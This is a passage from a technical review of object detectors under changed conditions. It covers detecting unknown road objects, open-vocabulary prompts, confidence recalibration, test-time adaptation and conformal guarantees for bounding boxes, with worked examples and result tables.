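These false-alarm rates come from validation images in the same dataset as the reference boxes. In fog, the features of ordinary cars could also become unusual, so the 5% limit might no longer hold. The score also partly reflects the image around the object. When Lee and colleagues placed boxes on empty background in VOC and Open Images pictures, PLUM still separated the two sets with an AUROC of 73.5%, where 50% would have been ideal. PLUM also accepted a zebra that closely resembled a horse.

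Even a 5% false-alarm rate can be too high if unknown objects are rare. The BDD100K test compared 206,339 detections from familiar images with 2,382 from the COCO images. With a threshold that keeps 95% of familiar detections, PLUM would flag about 10,300 familiar detections and about 1,800 COCO detections, so only 15% of its flags would be right. The ratio of familiar to COCO detections is specific to this benchmark, but unknown objects are probably even rarer on most roads.

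### Painting unknown objects into street scenes

Detectors can find the objects they now ignore only if training changes which boxes they draw. Ilyas and colleagues do this with artificial images. They asked ChatGPT for objects that would be unusual in a street and obtained 90 classes, including household items and animals. They used the image generator Stable Diffusion to add these objects to street scenes, either in place of a known object or on an empty stretch of road. They then trained detectors on the edited scenes with one additional class for all unknown objects.

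The generator does not always paint what the prompt describes, so Ilyas and colleagues used Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector, to check each painted object and correct its box. It found 1,307 places where the generator had replaced a car with another car. Restoring the original cars and their labels raised the detector's AP for cars from 51.0 to 54.7.

They compared the method with VOS and with an ordinary detector whose every detection counted as a possible unknown object. The table gives the share of real unknown objects found, with the number of false positives in brackets.

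| Test images | Ordinary detector | VOS | Trained on painted objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | 25.5% (144) | 2.9% (17) | 85.2% (471) |
| RoadAnomaly | 60.9% (6,772) | 39.8% (2,359) | 57.3% (1,222) |
| LostAndFound | 28.7% (3,932) | 17.3% (921) | 64.6% (2,565) |

The new method did best on RoadObstacle, where small objects lie on the road much as they do in the edited training images. Even there, about half of its detections of unknown objects were wrong. RoadAnomaly consists of web photographs taken from other viewpoints, and some photographs show dense groups such as a flock of sheep. On this dataset, the new method found slightly fewer objects than the ordinary detector but had less than a fifth as many false positives.

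Most of the detector's ability to find unknown objects carried over to objects outside its training list. Of the 90 painted classes it trained on, 20 also appear in the test images, so it could have just learned those classes. But when Ilyas and colleagues removed those 20 from training, AP for unknown objects fell by at most 1.5 points for a closed-set detector, one with a fixed list of classes. It lost less than 1 point when they removed 20 classes that do not appear in the tests.

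The extra class slightly reduced accuracy on known objects. Average AP fell from 40.8 to 38.8, with larger losses for bicycles (3.5 points) and trailers (3.2 points), which are rare in the training data. Keeping only a quarter of the edited images avoided most of this loss. In that test, AP on known classes fell only from 40.4 to 40.0. AP on RoadObstacle still rose from 12.0 to 46.4, compared with 48.7 for the full set.

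### Can a text prompt find the unknown?

An open-vocabulary detector does not need a fixed class list, so it could find a sofa on the road if the prompt included "sofa". But nobody can list in advance everything that might lie on a road, so the prompt has to use general words. Without special training, Grounding DINO reached an AP of 48.3 on RoadObstacle, about the same as the 48.7 of a closed-set detector trained on painted objects. Training Grounding DINO on the painted objects raised its AP to 54.3. In a separate test, naming the extra class "anomaly" instead of "OOD" (out-of-distribution) raised AP by 5.5 points on RoadAnomaly but lowered it by 1.7 on LostAndFound.

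These detectors can also report things that are not there. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue*, tested four of them on forest images like those a search drone might take. With a prompt naming a person and five kinds of belongings, all four scored similarly, with an AP for people between 54 and 58. But on 4,400 images without people, at a threshold of 0.25, their false alarms differed widely. GLIP reported about 21 people per image, OmDet-Turbo reported at least one in 43% of images, and Grounding DINO did so in 27%. OWLv2 reported none, but this may be because its scores are lower, in which case the same threshold could also remove detections of real people.

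The other words in a prompt can change these results. With only "person" in the prompt, Grounding DINO made 3,977 false detections of people in the same images, 74% of them on belongings such as clothes or bags. Adding the names of the belongings reduced the total to 1,467. After fine-tuning on forest images, the short prompt produced 5,172 false detections and the long one 301. Kim and colleagues suggest that a detector may label a bag as a person when no better label is available, but they do not consider this proven. The longer prompt did not improve GLIP without fine-tuning, and OWLv2 gave the same results with both prompts.

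*The Cost of Omission* (2026) found that adding the names of other objects in the image to a short prompt raised one detector's accuracy, measured as AP at an IoU of 0.5, by 12.43 points, even though the detector could still report only the original classes. Adding an equal number of names of absent objects helped little. The experiment took the names from human labels, which a car does not have for an unknown object.

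A detector may also give a high score to the wrong object. *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (2026) tested whether the confidence of three open-vocabulary detectors shows that a particular object is visible. In real video, a detector reported a hidden target as present in almost every frame, but it had placed the box on another object of the same category. A robot that relied on the score could mistake that object for its target.

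A prompted model can also check another detector's output. *SAM3-O2D2* (Görnhardt, Bartels and Fingscheidt, 2026) uses the class names that a detector reports as prompts for SAM3, a large model that finds objects from text. If the detector reports a cow, SAM3 searches the image for cows. The detection counts as unknown unless SAM3 finds a cow with enough confidence and an IoU of at least 0.2 with the reported box. The check takes about 0.1 seconds per frame on a data-centre graphics processor.

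Görnhardt and colleagues measured an AUROC of 94.6% to 98.5% on the standard benchmark, and still 94.1% on images in which known and unknown objects can appear together, as on a real road. With VOC as the known classes and COCO images as the unknowns, the AUROC was 98.2% for well-lit objects, 94.9% for dark ones and 90.8% for small ones. An earlier method, RONIN, uses an image generator to repaint each object as the reported class and compares the result with the original. Its AUROC on small objects was 51.1%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

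SAM3 can repeat a detector's mistake. In one image, the detector labeled a pineapple as a potted plant, and SAM3 confirmed the label. SAM3 also cannot check objects that the detector misses. Depending on the detector's training data and the test set, 37% to 76% of the frames with unknown objects had no detections for SAM3 to check.

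## Can recalibration keep confidence accurate after conditions change?

If a detector's confidence scores are wrong in a consistent way, an engineer can correct them without changing the detector. The engineer runs the detector on a calibration set (labelled data held out from training) and fits a function, called a post-hoc calibrator, that maps each raw score to a corrected one. The calibrator takes almost no time to run and can work very well on data similar to the calibration set. In fog or in another city, however, the scores may be wrong in a different way from the one the calibrator was fitted to correct.

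### Three ways to rescale a score

Two common calibrators start from the logit of a score p, which is z = ln(p / (1 − p)). They change the logit and convert it back into a score with the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)):

temperature scaling: q = σ(z / T)

Platt scaling: q = σ(az + b)

A score of 0.8 has a logit of 1.39. Temperature scaling with T = 2 halves the logit to 0.69, which lowers the score to 0.67. Platt scaling with a = 0.5 and b = −0.4 gives a logit of 0.29 and a score of 0.57. The engineer chooses T, or a and b, to minimise the average loss on the calibration set. For a recalibrated score q, the loss is −ln q if the detection is correct and −ln(1 − q) if it is wrong.

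A temperature above 1 pulls all scores towards 0.5, and one below 1 pushes them away from it. Temperature scaling cannot correct a detector whose scores are all too high, because any temperature that lowers the scores above 0.5 raises those below it. Platt scaling can, because the offset b moves every logit in the same direction.

Isotonic regression corrects scores without a fixed formula, requiring only that a higher raw score never gets a lower corrected score. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) traces its use for calibration to a 2002 paper, which relied on an older algorithm for pooling neighbouring values that are in the wrong order. Suppose a calibration set has ten detections at each of the scores 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, of which 4, 6, 5 and 9 are correct. Precision falls from 0.6 at a score of 0.7 to 0.5 at a score of 0.8, so the algorithm merges these two groups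 and corrects both scores to their joint precision, 11/20, or 0.55.

This flexibility requires more data. For a lidar detector in *Query2Uncertainty*, Platt scaling had 2 adjustable parameters and isotonic regression had 330. With a separate calibrator for each of ten classes, Platt scaling had 20 and isotonic regression had 1,364.

Platt scaling could correct all three of the invented shifts described earlier, with different values of a and b for each. The wet evening with four times as much clutter needs a = 1 and b = −ln 4. Fog that makes objects and clutter look more alike needs a = 0.5 and b = 0, which is the same as a temperature of 2. Fog that makes only the objects fainter needs a = 0.5 and b = 0.5. But an engineer who calibrated the detector in clear weather would find a = 1 and b = 0, which leaves the confidence scores unchanged.

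### Losses that aim at calibration

Developers can instead add a term to the training loss that penalises badly calibrated scores. Munir, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Precision and Confidence*, divide the detections in each training batch by whether they are correct and whether they score above a threshold. The loss is

L = ln(1 + (correct but unconfident + wrong but confident) / (correct and confident + wrong and unconfident))

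If a batch has 5 correct and confident detections, 2 wrong and unconfident, 1 correct but unconfident and 2 wrong but confident, the loss is ln(1 + 3/7), or 0.36. Training needs a loss that changes smoothly, but counts change in jumps, so the version used in training replaces them with smooth functions of the scores. The loss rewards high scores for correct detections and low scores for wrong ones. Calibration is slightly different because it requires, for example, that 70% of the detections scored 0.7 be correct.

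On COCO, this loss lowered the D-ECE of Deformable DETR from 12.8 to 10.3, while temperature scaling raised it to 14.2. On corrupted COCO images, the loss lowered it from 10.8 to 9.4, while temperature scaling raised it to 12.3. Temperature scaling may have done worse partly because Munir and colleagues fitted the temperature on images from another dataset, Objects365, so these results don't clearly show that training losses are better than post-hoc calibrators.

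Training itself may cause overconfidence. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, trained an image classifier for 200 passes through its data and found the lowest calibration error at about pass 60. Further training improved accuracy only marginally and made calibration worse. Their method keeps the final model's predictions close to those of the earlier, better calibrated model. They tested classifiers and language models but no detectors, and the detector Deformable DETR was better calibrated on Cityscapes after longer training.

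### The study that reversed the ranking

Kuzucu and colleagues repeated the comparison, fitting the calibrators on part of COCO's validation set and testing on the rest, so that the calibration data matched the test data. Isotonic regression lowered the D-ECE of Deformable DETR from 12.8 to 1.3, and Platt scaling lowered it to 0.9. Cal-DETR, the best of five training methods, lowered it only to 8.7, and the worst raised it to 15.6.

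With isotonic regression fitted on Objects365 instead, D-ECE on COCO rose to 14.2. A calibrator can increase calibration error if the same score corresponds to different accuracy in the two datasets. For example, if detections scored 0.6 were right 50% of the time in the calibration images but 75% of the time in use, the calibrator would lower the score to 0.5 when it should raise it to 0.75.

Calibrating on the wrong images can also reduce accuracy, because engineers often use the same images to choose the operating threshold. In a test of temperature scaling, using Objects365 images for both steps raised the LRP error on COCO from 57.3 to 61.5.

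Kuzucu and colleagues also adapted the calibrators to detection. They fitted one calibrator per class and left out the lowest-scoring detections, which would otherwise dominate the fit. To reduce LaECE0, they used each box's IoU as the calibration target instead of 0 or 1. They then chose a new operating threshold, because recalibration changes which detections score above 0.5.

On Cityscapes, a single temperature for all classes left LaECE0 at 20.9, slightly worse than the 20.3 without calibration. Fitting one temperature per class, without the lowest-scoring detections, lowered it to 12.7. Platt scaling lowered it to 9.6 and isotonic regression to 9.0. Isotonic regression also worked across 14 detectors with very different designs on COCO, reducing LaECE0 from between 10.6 and 34.4 to between 6.7 and 8.9.

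*Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) concludes that calibration during training is worthwhile only if it targets something rescaling cannot recover. Its example is very small people in infrared images from drones. If a box 6 pixels wide is shifted 2 pixels sideways, its IoU is 0.5, so a tiny error can change whether the box is labeled correct or wrong. To avoid this problem, the paper's training loss uses a different measure of box fit.

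### Does the correction survive a shift?

Kuzucu and colleagues then tested the same calibrators on changed images without refitting them. The table gives LaECE0 for Deformable DETR. Obj45K contains about 45,000 images from Objects365.

| Test images | Uncalibrated | Cal-DETR | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 12.7 | 11.6 | 9.6 | 7.7 |
| COCO, corrupted | 14.6 | 13.8 | 12.8 | 10.7 |
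| Obj45K | 16.4 | 18.8 | 17.0 | 17.2 |
| Cityscapes | 20.3 | 21.3 | 9.6 | 9.0 |
| Cityscapes, corrupted | 21.4 | 23.0 | 17.7 | 16.4 |
| Foggy Cityscapes | 18.5 | 20.0 | 11.3 | 10.0 |

Isotonic regression kept most of its benefit in fog, where it lowered the error by 8.5 points, compared with 11.3 in clear weather. On the corrupted Cityscapes images, the benefit shrank to 5.0 points. On Obj45K, isotonic regression made LaECE0 slightly worse.

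The correction probably worked in fog because the detector's scores were still wrong in much the same way. Before correction, the errors on Cityscapes and Foggy Cityscapes were similar. Real weather changes more than synthetic fog does, so an old correction could be less suitable in real weather.

On Obj45K, recalibration brought individual scores closer to the true overlaps on average, even though the gaps between average score and average overlap within the bins grew slightly. LaACE0, which measures the difference between each score and the IoU of its own box, improved from 35.8 to 33.3.

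### Adjusting the correction for unfamiliar objects

An ordinary calibrator gives every detection with the same class and score the same correction. *Query2Uncertainty* also considers how familiar the object looks to the detector. It uses DETR-type detectors that report 3D boxes, one with six cameras and one with lidar. In the last decoder layer, each query is a list of 256 numbers, from which the detector computes the class and the box. The method has four steps:

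1. Run the trained detector on its training data and store the queries that led to correct detections.
2. For each class, fit a normalising flow to the stored queries. This is a network that estimates the probability density at any point, which is high where many stored queries lie close together.
3. For a new detection, compute the density of its query and express it as d, the number of standard deviations above or below the average for the calibration set. A strongly negative d indicates an unfamiliar object.
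4. Use d to adjust the calibrator.

For temperature scaling, the adjustment is

T(d) = T × (1 + γ tanh(sd))

where the fit determines T and s. The tanh function stays between −1 and 1, so with the chosen γ of 0.2 the temperature can change by at most 20%. If T is 1.5, it can range from 1.2 to 1.8, and a raw score of 0.8 becomes something between 0.76 and 0.68. The limit prevents extreme densities from causing extreme corrections, but it also means that a completely unfamiliar object can keep a fairly high score.

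The isotonic version has no such limit. It combines the score and the density into one number, u = w₁p + w₂d + b, and fits isotonic regression to u. Two detections with the same raw score can then get quite different corrected scores.

All these values come from a calibration set of ordinary nuScenes data. The method therefore has to learn from differences among familiar scenes how much confidence should fall with density, and then apply this to snow or darkness.

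### How much does density add?

The corrupted test data covered snow, fog, blur and other changes at three levels of severity. These are the D-ECE values, averaged over operating thresholds from 0.05 to 0.60:

| Calibrator | Camera, clean | Camera, corrupted | Lidar, clean | Lidar, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| Isotonic, all classes together | 7.5 | 12.0 | 9.9 | 15.7 |
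| The same with density | 7.2 | 10.8 | 5.2 | 10.0 |
| Isotonic, one per class | 3.0 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 7.1 |
| The same with density | 3.0 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 6.9 |

In *Query2Uncertainty*, using a separate calibrator for each class lowered the error on corrupted data from 13.0 to 7.4 for the camera detector and from 22.5 to 7.1 for lidar. Even so, the camera error after this calibration was more than twice as high on corrupted data as on clean data. A single calibrator for all classes lowered the camera error only to 12.0. The paper describes ordinary calibrators as close to the uncalibrated model under corruption, which fits this last result but not the class-wise ones.

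Most of the improvement came from calibrating each class separately. On corrupted camera data, this lowered D-ECE by 5.6 points, and adding density lowered it by another 0.2. Density helped much more when all classes shared one calibrator, especially with lidar. This may be because density partly reflects an object's class, which the shared calibrator otherwise ignores.

The small average gain for the camera detector came from darkness, where density lowered the error of class-wise isotonic regression from 8.4 to 6.5. Density also helped slightly in snow and excessive brightness, but it raised the error from 5.9 to 6.9 in fog and from 6.3 to 6.7 with motion blur. Excluding darkness, the average error would have been 7.4 with density and 7.2 without it. For lidar, density made the results worse in snow, fog and motion blur, but better when the sensor had fewer laser beams. A query's unfamiliarity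 therefore doesn't consistently indicate how far its score should fall.

Adding density helped somewhat more on the other measures. On corrupted data, it lowered LaECE from 24.3 to 22.2 for the camera and from 11.1 to 9.3 for lidar. It also improved the calibration of the error estimates for box positions. The miscalibration area for lidar box centres was 0.064 without calibration, 0.053 with class-wise temperature scaling and 0.040 with density added. But when the lidar data was spatially misaligned, adding density raised the miscalibration area from 0.076 to 0.089.

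Using density helped most when the location changed. When the camera detector was trained and calibrated on scenes from Boston and tested in Singapore, D-ECE was 10.1 without calibration, 5.1 with class-wise isotonic regression and 3.6 with density. This is encouraging because a new city can change both the objects and their surroundings, but the result covers only one detector and one pair of cities from the same dataset.

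The normalising flow takes about 9 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics processor. A simpler density model takes 0.6 milliseconds, but with it, D-ECE on corrupted camera data was 7.43, almost the same as the 7.45 without a density model.

### Measuring how strange the image is

Another approach raises the temperature when the whole image looks unusual. Mao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction*, tested this on a small robot car driving around an indoor track. Their network predicts safety rather than detecting objects. It uses a camera image to estimate the probability that the car will still be safely on the track up to 50 steps later.

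A second network, trained on normal driving, compresses each image and tries to reconstruct it. It reconstructs unfamiliar images badly, and the size of the error gives a perception score, ρ, between 0 and 1. A dynamics score, δ, measures unusual steering and motion. The temperature is

T = T₀ × exp(w₁ρ + w₂δ)

If T₀ is 1 and the exponent is 0.7, the temperature is about 2, so a probability of 0.8 falls to 0.67. In a normal scene, both scores are near zero, so the temperature stays near T₀. Before applying the temperature, the system averages its predictions over the original image and eight slightly altered versions of it.

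Mao and colleagues fitted the weights on normal data and artificial disturbances, such as added fog and mismatched steering commands. They then tested the car in darkness, with blurred images, with noisy steering and throttle commands, and with processing delays, none of which they had used for fitting. The average calibration error over 22,253 frames was:

| Method | Calibration error |
|---|---|
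| No calibration | 0.274 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.233 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.218 |
| Temperature based on feature density | 0.184 |
| Averaging over altered images only | 0.162 |
| Averaging with the perception score | 0.116 |
| Averaging with both scores | 0.116 |

Averaging alone did better than all the standard calibrators, and adding the perception score gave another large improvement. The dynamics score did not help on average. Mao and colleagues' explanation is that a steering fault soon takes the car off its usual path, so the camera images become unusual too.

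Better calibration did not give the network the information it lacked. In normal conditions, the network assigned a higher probability of safety to a safe moment than to an unsafe one 94% of the time. In darkness, this fell to 68%, and to only 55% when predicting 50 steps ahead, which is close to guessing. A calibrator can move such predictions towards 0.5 to show that they are unreliable, but the car then needs another way to determine whether it is safe.

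The method also assumes that the network is about equally unreliable on images with equal anomaly scores, whatever the cause. The density results for fog and darkness suggest this may not hold for detectors. A higher temperature can also move a detector's score in the wrong direction. On the wet evening with four times as much clutter, a score of 0.2 should fall to 0.06, but a temperature of 2 would raise it to 0.33.

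### Adapting without labels

Post-hoc calibrators assume that the calibration and test data come from the same distribution, as *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) points out. A car driving in fog collects many new images but has no labels for them. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) proposes calibrating on these unlabeled images, using an estimate of the model's accuracy in place of labels. The corrected scores can only be as good as that estimate.

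Test-time adaptation goes further and changes the detector's weights while it is in use. *FogTTA* (Abedi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adapted the RF-DETR detector from clear to foggy Cityscapes images. For each new image, the deployed detector (the "teacher") produces detections, and the system keeps those scored 0.3 or higher as pseudo-labels in place of human labels. A copy of the detector (the "student") then learns to reproduce them on a heavily altered version of the image. After each step, the teacher's weights move 0.1% of the way towards the student's, so one bad image has little effect.

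After one pass through the foggy training images, AP at an IoU of 0.5 rose from 56.1 to 57.6 on separate foggy images. A detector trained on labeled foggy images reached 60.8, so adaptation closed about a third of the gap. Abedi and colleagues measured accuracy but not calibration, so it is unclear whether the confidence scores became more reliable.

Adaptation depends on the scores that the fog has made unreliable. A high threshold for pseudo-labels leaves many real objects unlabeled, while a low one makes the student learn from more false detections. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of detection in changed conditions, warns that confident mistakes can reinforce themselves in this way. It also warns that calibration can get worse even when adaptation makes the features of old and new images more alike.

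Many adaptation methods minimise entropy, which means that they change the weights to make the network's predictions more certain, whether or not they are correct. Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested one such method on image classifiers in *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, using small photographs with artificial noise. The calibration error tripled as adaptation continued, even though the type of noise stayed the same.

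Nam and colleagues' remedy creates several versions of an image's internal features, each with the same content but a different visual style. The starting confidence is the share of versions that keep the original class, so it is 0.75 if 15 of 20 versions agree. The method then lowers this value if the model shows signs of collapse, meaning it has stopped responding to the image's content. This reduced calibration error by 13 percentage points on average compared with conventional methods, but they acknowledge that calibration cannot repair a collapsed model.

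Collapse can also mean that a model assigns nearly all its pseudo-labels to a few classes. *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) counters this by keeping the mix of classes in recent pseudo-labels close to a chosen target. This reduced the build-up of errors, but the target is not an estimate of the real mix. On a motorway with hundreds of cars and no cyclists, a detector should report mostly cars, so a target that is too even could cause new errors.

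### Objects without a score

Missed objects have no score to correct, which is also why Munir and colleagues left them out of their training loss.

Rescaling can recover an object whose box scored just below the operating threshold. But in the example of fog that makes only the objects fainter, correcting the scores and keeping a threshold of 0.5 accepts the same boxes as lowering the threshold to 0.27 on the original scores, including the additional clutter. A calibrator that uses density can change the order of the detections, but it can only rescore boxes the detector has produced.

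On Foggy Cityscapes, isotonic regression nearly halved the calibration error LaECE0, but the LRP error, which includes missed objects, went from 69.4 to 69.5, compared with about 57 in clear weather. In a driver-assistance system, the corrected scores would be a more reliable guide to which detections to trust in fog, but the system would miss about as many pedestrians as before.

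## What do conformal guarantees cover, and when do they lapse?

Conformal prediction limits how often a box will be wrong, whereas recalibration only makes scores more accurate on average. The engineer chooses a miss rate, such as 10%, and the method widens the predictions enough that the truth falls outside them at most 10% of the time. It works with any detector, even one with poor uncertainty estimates, because it relies only on errors measured on a calibration set. But the guarantee requires the calibration data and the data encountered in use to be exchangeable, and a change of weather or place can break this condition.

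### A margin for one edge

The simplest version is split conformal prediction, which keeps the calibration data separate from the training data. Suppose an engineer has 99 labelled objects that the detector found, and measures the distance in pixels between each object's detected and true left edges. For a miss rate of 10%, the margin on either side of a new prediction is the 90th smallest of these errors. If that error is 7 pixels and the detector places a new left edge at pixel 400, the interval runs from 393 to 407.

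To see why this works, add the unknown error of the new object to the 99 known ones. If all 100 errors are exchangeable, the new error has the same chance of taking any rank from 1 to 100. It lies within the margin if its rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90%. For n calibration errors and a miss rate α, the general rule is

margin = the k-th smallest error, where k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

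The argument does not depend on how the errors are distributed or how good the detector is, though a bad detector gets a wide margin. A stricter guarantee needs more data. For a miss rate of 1%, the margin is the largest error in the set if there are 99 errors, and with fewer than 99 the rule gives no finite margin.

The 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new objects. If the errors are independent, the true coverage of a margin based on 99 errors varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. With 999 errors, the standard deviation is about 1 point.

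Consecutive video frames are not independent, because they show the same objects in the same light. *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (Andéol, Fel and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses frames taken at least five seconds apart from videos of 41 French railway lines. The 3,414 images show the view from the driver's cab, and the task is to find the signals.

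### Four edges at once

If each edge has a miss rate of 10%, at least 60% of boxes will have all four edges inside their intervals. The share is 60% if no box has more than one miss, 66% if misses are independent, and 90% if they always occur together.

The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed miss rate equally among the four edges. To cover 90% of whole boxes, each edge is allowed a miss rate of 2.5%, so its margin becomes the 98th smallest of the 99 errors instead of the 90th. The correction is valid however the errors are related, but the margins are wider than necessary if the errors tend to occur together.

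Another method adds less excess margin by recording the largest of the four errors for each object and setting one margin from those. Andéol and colleagues compared the two methods on railway signals with a coverage target of 90%. With the DiffusionDet detector, the Bonferroni margins covered 96% of the true boxes and made the predicted boxes 1.88 times as large (measured as the square root of the area). The largest-error method covered 92% and made the predicted boxes 1.53 times as large.

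These margins only push the edges outward, so that the enlarged box contains the whole object. *TriCCOT* (Dorise, Bellizzi and colleagues, 2026) adjusts boxes in satellite images in a similar way before a second network classifies their contents. *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction* (Timans, Straehle and colleagues, 2024) instead gives each edge an outer and an inner limit. A car could avoid an object by staying outside the outer limits, and a robot could grip one within the inner limits.

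### Margins that vary from box to box

A fixed margin of 7 pixels is large for a distant pedestrian 10 pixels wide and may be too small for a nearby lorry. The margin can instead be proportional to the size of the box, but it can then become too large to be useful for people close to the camera. Andéol and colleagues explain that de Grancey and colleagues preferred fixed margins for this reason in a 2022 study of pedestrian detection from vehicles.

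The engineer can also scale the margin by the detector's own estimate of its error. To do this, the engineer divides each calibration error by the stated standard deviation σ and takes the 90th smallest ratio, q. The margin for a new edge is q × σ. If q is 2, an edge with a σ of 3 pixels gets a margin of 6 pixels, and one with a σ of 10 gets 20. If σ is a poor estimate, the guarantee still holds because the ratios are exchangeable too, but the wide margins will often be on boxes that don't need them.

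Timans and colleagues take σ from the spread of an ensemble. They also calculate separate margins for each class, so a box could get the wrong margins if the detector reports the wrong class. To address this, they first build a set of classes that contains the true one 99% of the time, then use the whole set to choose the box margins. According to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, their intervals covered 88% of boxes on COCO against a target of 90%, while those from an ordinary ensemble covered 21%.

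Ries and colleagues take σ from a variance head, which needs less compute than an ensemble. They trained one EfficientDet-D0 detector on KITTI and another on BDD100K (BDD). They also ran the BDD detector on CODA, a collection of unusual road scenes, using the eight classes that the two datasets share. They allowed each of the four edges a miss rate of 10%, so the guaranteed coverage for whole boxes was only 60%. The results are averages over 100 random splits, each with 80% of the data for calibration and 20% for evaluation. IoU compares the enlarged box with the true one.

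| Dataset | Detections | Coverage, fixed margins | Coverage, scaled margins | IoU, fixed margins | IoU, scaled margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 1,589 | 75% | 72% | 75.0% | 80.4% |
| BDD | 37,189 | 74% | 72% | 43.2% | 46.2% |
| CODA | 4,931 | 72% | 70% | 44.8% | 50.6% |

Coverage was well above 60% everywhere. It also exceeded the 66% expected if errors on the four edges were independent, so those errors probably tend to occur together. Scaling made the boxes tighter on all three datasets. It also lowered coverage by 2 to 3 points, which may account for part of the improvement in IoU. But the interval score, which adds a penalty for each missed edge to the interval width, also improved, by 18% on KITTI, 8% on BDD and 11% on CODA.

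Recalibrating σ before using it added little. The most detailed version, with a separate correction for each edge and class, raised IoU on CODA from 50.6% to 51.1% and lowered coverage to 69%. Separate margins for each class also made little difference, perhaps because rare classes had too few calibration examples.

Scaling helped most when Ries and colleagues added a set of possible classes, as Timans and colleagues do. Ries and colleagues tested this only on KITTI, where the sets contained 1.77 classes on average. With a miss rate of 5% per edge, fixed and scaled margins both covered 88% of boxes, but scaling raised IoU from 59.0% to 70.2%. Because coverage was equal, this is the clearest evidence that scaling puts wide margins where they are needed.

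### Did the guarantee carry over to CODA?

Ries and colleagues present CODA as a test under distribution shift. The detector was outside its training domain, but the margins were probably calibrated on CODA's own labelled images, because the paper describes the same random 80/20 split for all experiments and lists it for CODA. A random split makes the calibration and evaluation data exchangeable, so coverage should stay above 60% even if the detector is poor.

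*Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* notes that calibration and test data must match each other but can differ from the training data. An engineer could therefore take a detector to a new city and restore the guarantee by labelling some images there for calibration. But the experiment does not show how margins fitted on BDD would perform on CODA.

If errors follow a bell curve and fog doubles all of them, a margin that covered 90% of left edges in clear weather would cover only 59%. With Bonferroni margins and independent errors, the share of whole boxes covered would fall from 90% to 30%. Scaled margins would keep their coverage if σ doubled too, but a variance head trained on clear images may not increase σ that much.

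In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) tested a conformal guarantee under new conditions. They trained networks to recognise tumour tissue in images from three clinics and calibrated them on 1,000 images. Coverage was correct on new images from the same clinics but fell below the target on images from two other clinics. The guarantee also failed when only the proportions of tumour and healthy tissue changed. Recalibrating on 1,000 labelled images from the new clinics restored correct coverage.

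### An average over the objects that were found

Even without a shift, the guarantee applies only on average. If a car does 90% of its driving by day and 10% by night, coverage of 93% by day and 63% by night still averages 90%. Mehrtens and colleagues found such a gap in photographs of seven skin conditions. Overall coverage met the target, but coverage of harmless moles was too high and coverage of every other condition, including melanoma, was too low. Calibrating each group separately can correct this if the group has enough labelled examples. No method can guarantee coverage for every individual image without further assumptions.

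Box margins usually apply only to objects the detector found, which is a larger gap for road safety. Calibration leaves out missed objects because without a predicted box there is no edge error to measure. If a detector finds 60 of 100 pedestrians and its margins cover 90% of those 60, they cover 54 of the 100. The class sets of Timans and colleagues extend the guarantee to objects the detector mislabels, but not to objects it misses.

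This can make a detector that reports few boxes look better than it is. On the railway images, a fine-tuned YOLOv5m needed the smallest margins of the detectors tested, largely because it reported few boxes and those were accurate.

### Putting a limit on missed objects

Conformal risk control extends the method from a yes-or-no miss to any loss between 0 and 1 that can only fall as the output becomes more cautious. For a detector, the loss for an image can be the share of its objects that are missed. The engineer then chooses the least cautious setting λ for which

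(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Here Lᵢ(λ) is the loss on calibration image i, and the extra 1 allows for the worst possible loss on the new image. With 99 images and a limit of 10%, the losses can total at most 9, an average of 9.1% per image. Setting the edge margin to the 90th smallest error is a special case of this rule, because exactly 9 of the 99 errors are larger.

The engineer chooses what λ controls. Andéol and colleagues kept the operating threshold at 0.3 and used λ to enlarge the boxes until they covered enough of the signals, including those that had no box of their own. They tried two losses, the share of signals not completely covered and the average share of a signal's area not covered, each with a limit of 10%. The table shows how many times larger the boxes became and, for comparison, the margins for matched boxes.

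| Detector | Matched boxes only | Whole signals, all objects | Signal area, all objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDet | 1.53 | 3.22 | 1.56 |
| YOLOv5m | 1.35 | impossible | impossible |
| DETR | 1.81 | impossible | impossible |
| YOLOv5m, fine-tuned | 1.33 | 13.06 | 12.25 |
| DETR, fine-tuned | 1.61 | 3.36 | 2.16 |

Once missed signals counted, the fine-tuned YOLOv5m went from best to worst. Its boxes had to grow about thirteenfold in each direction to reach signals it had not detected, which made them useless for locating anything. Two detectors could not meet the limit with any margin, because they reported no box on too many of the images with signals. The losses also do not penalize false detections, so a box around the entire image would satisfy them.

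The operating threshold is a more natural setting to control. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* first lowers the threshold until the detector keeps enough boxes, then fits the box margins and class sets. Both steps use the same calibration data, which could invalidate the second guarantee. To prevent this, the method fits the margins with a slightly higher threshold than the detector will use. As a result, the margins tend to be a little too wide.

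*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* repeated this procedure with YOLOv8x on COCO. The combined error rate was between 8% and 10%, within the promised 10% limit, but the outputs were not always informative. One version, which matched each object with the nearest box, kept the boxes tight at 1.30 times their original size but listed about 41 possible classes per object. Another matched each object with the box that gave its class the highest probability, regardless of the box's location. This version listed fewer than one class per object on average but made the boxes 17.7 times as large.

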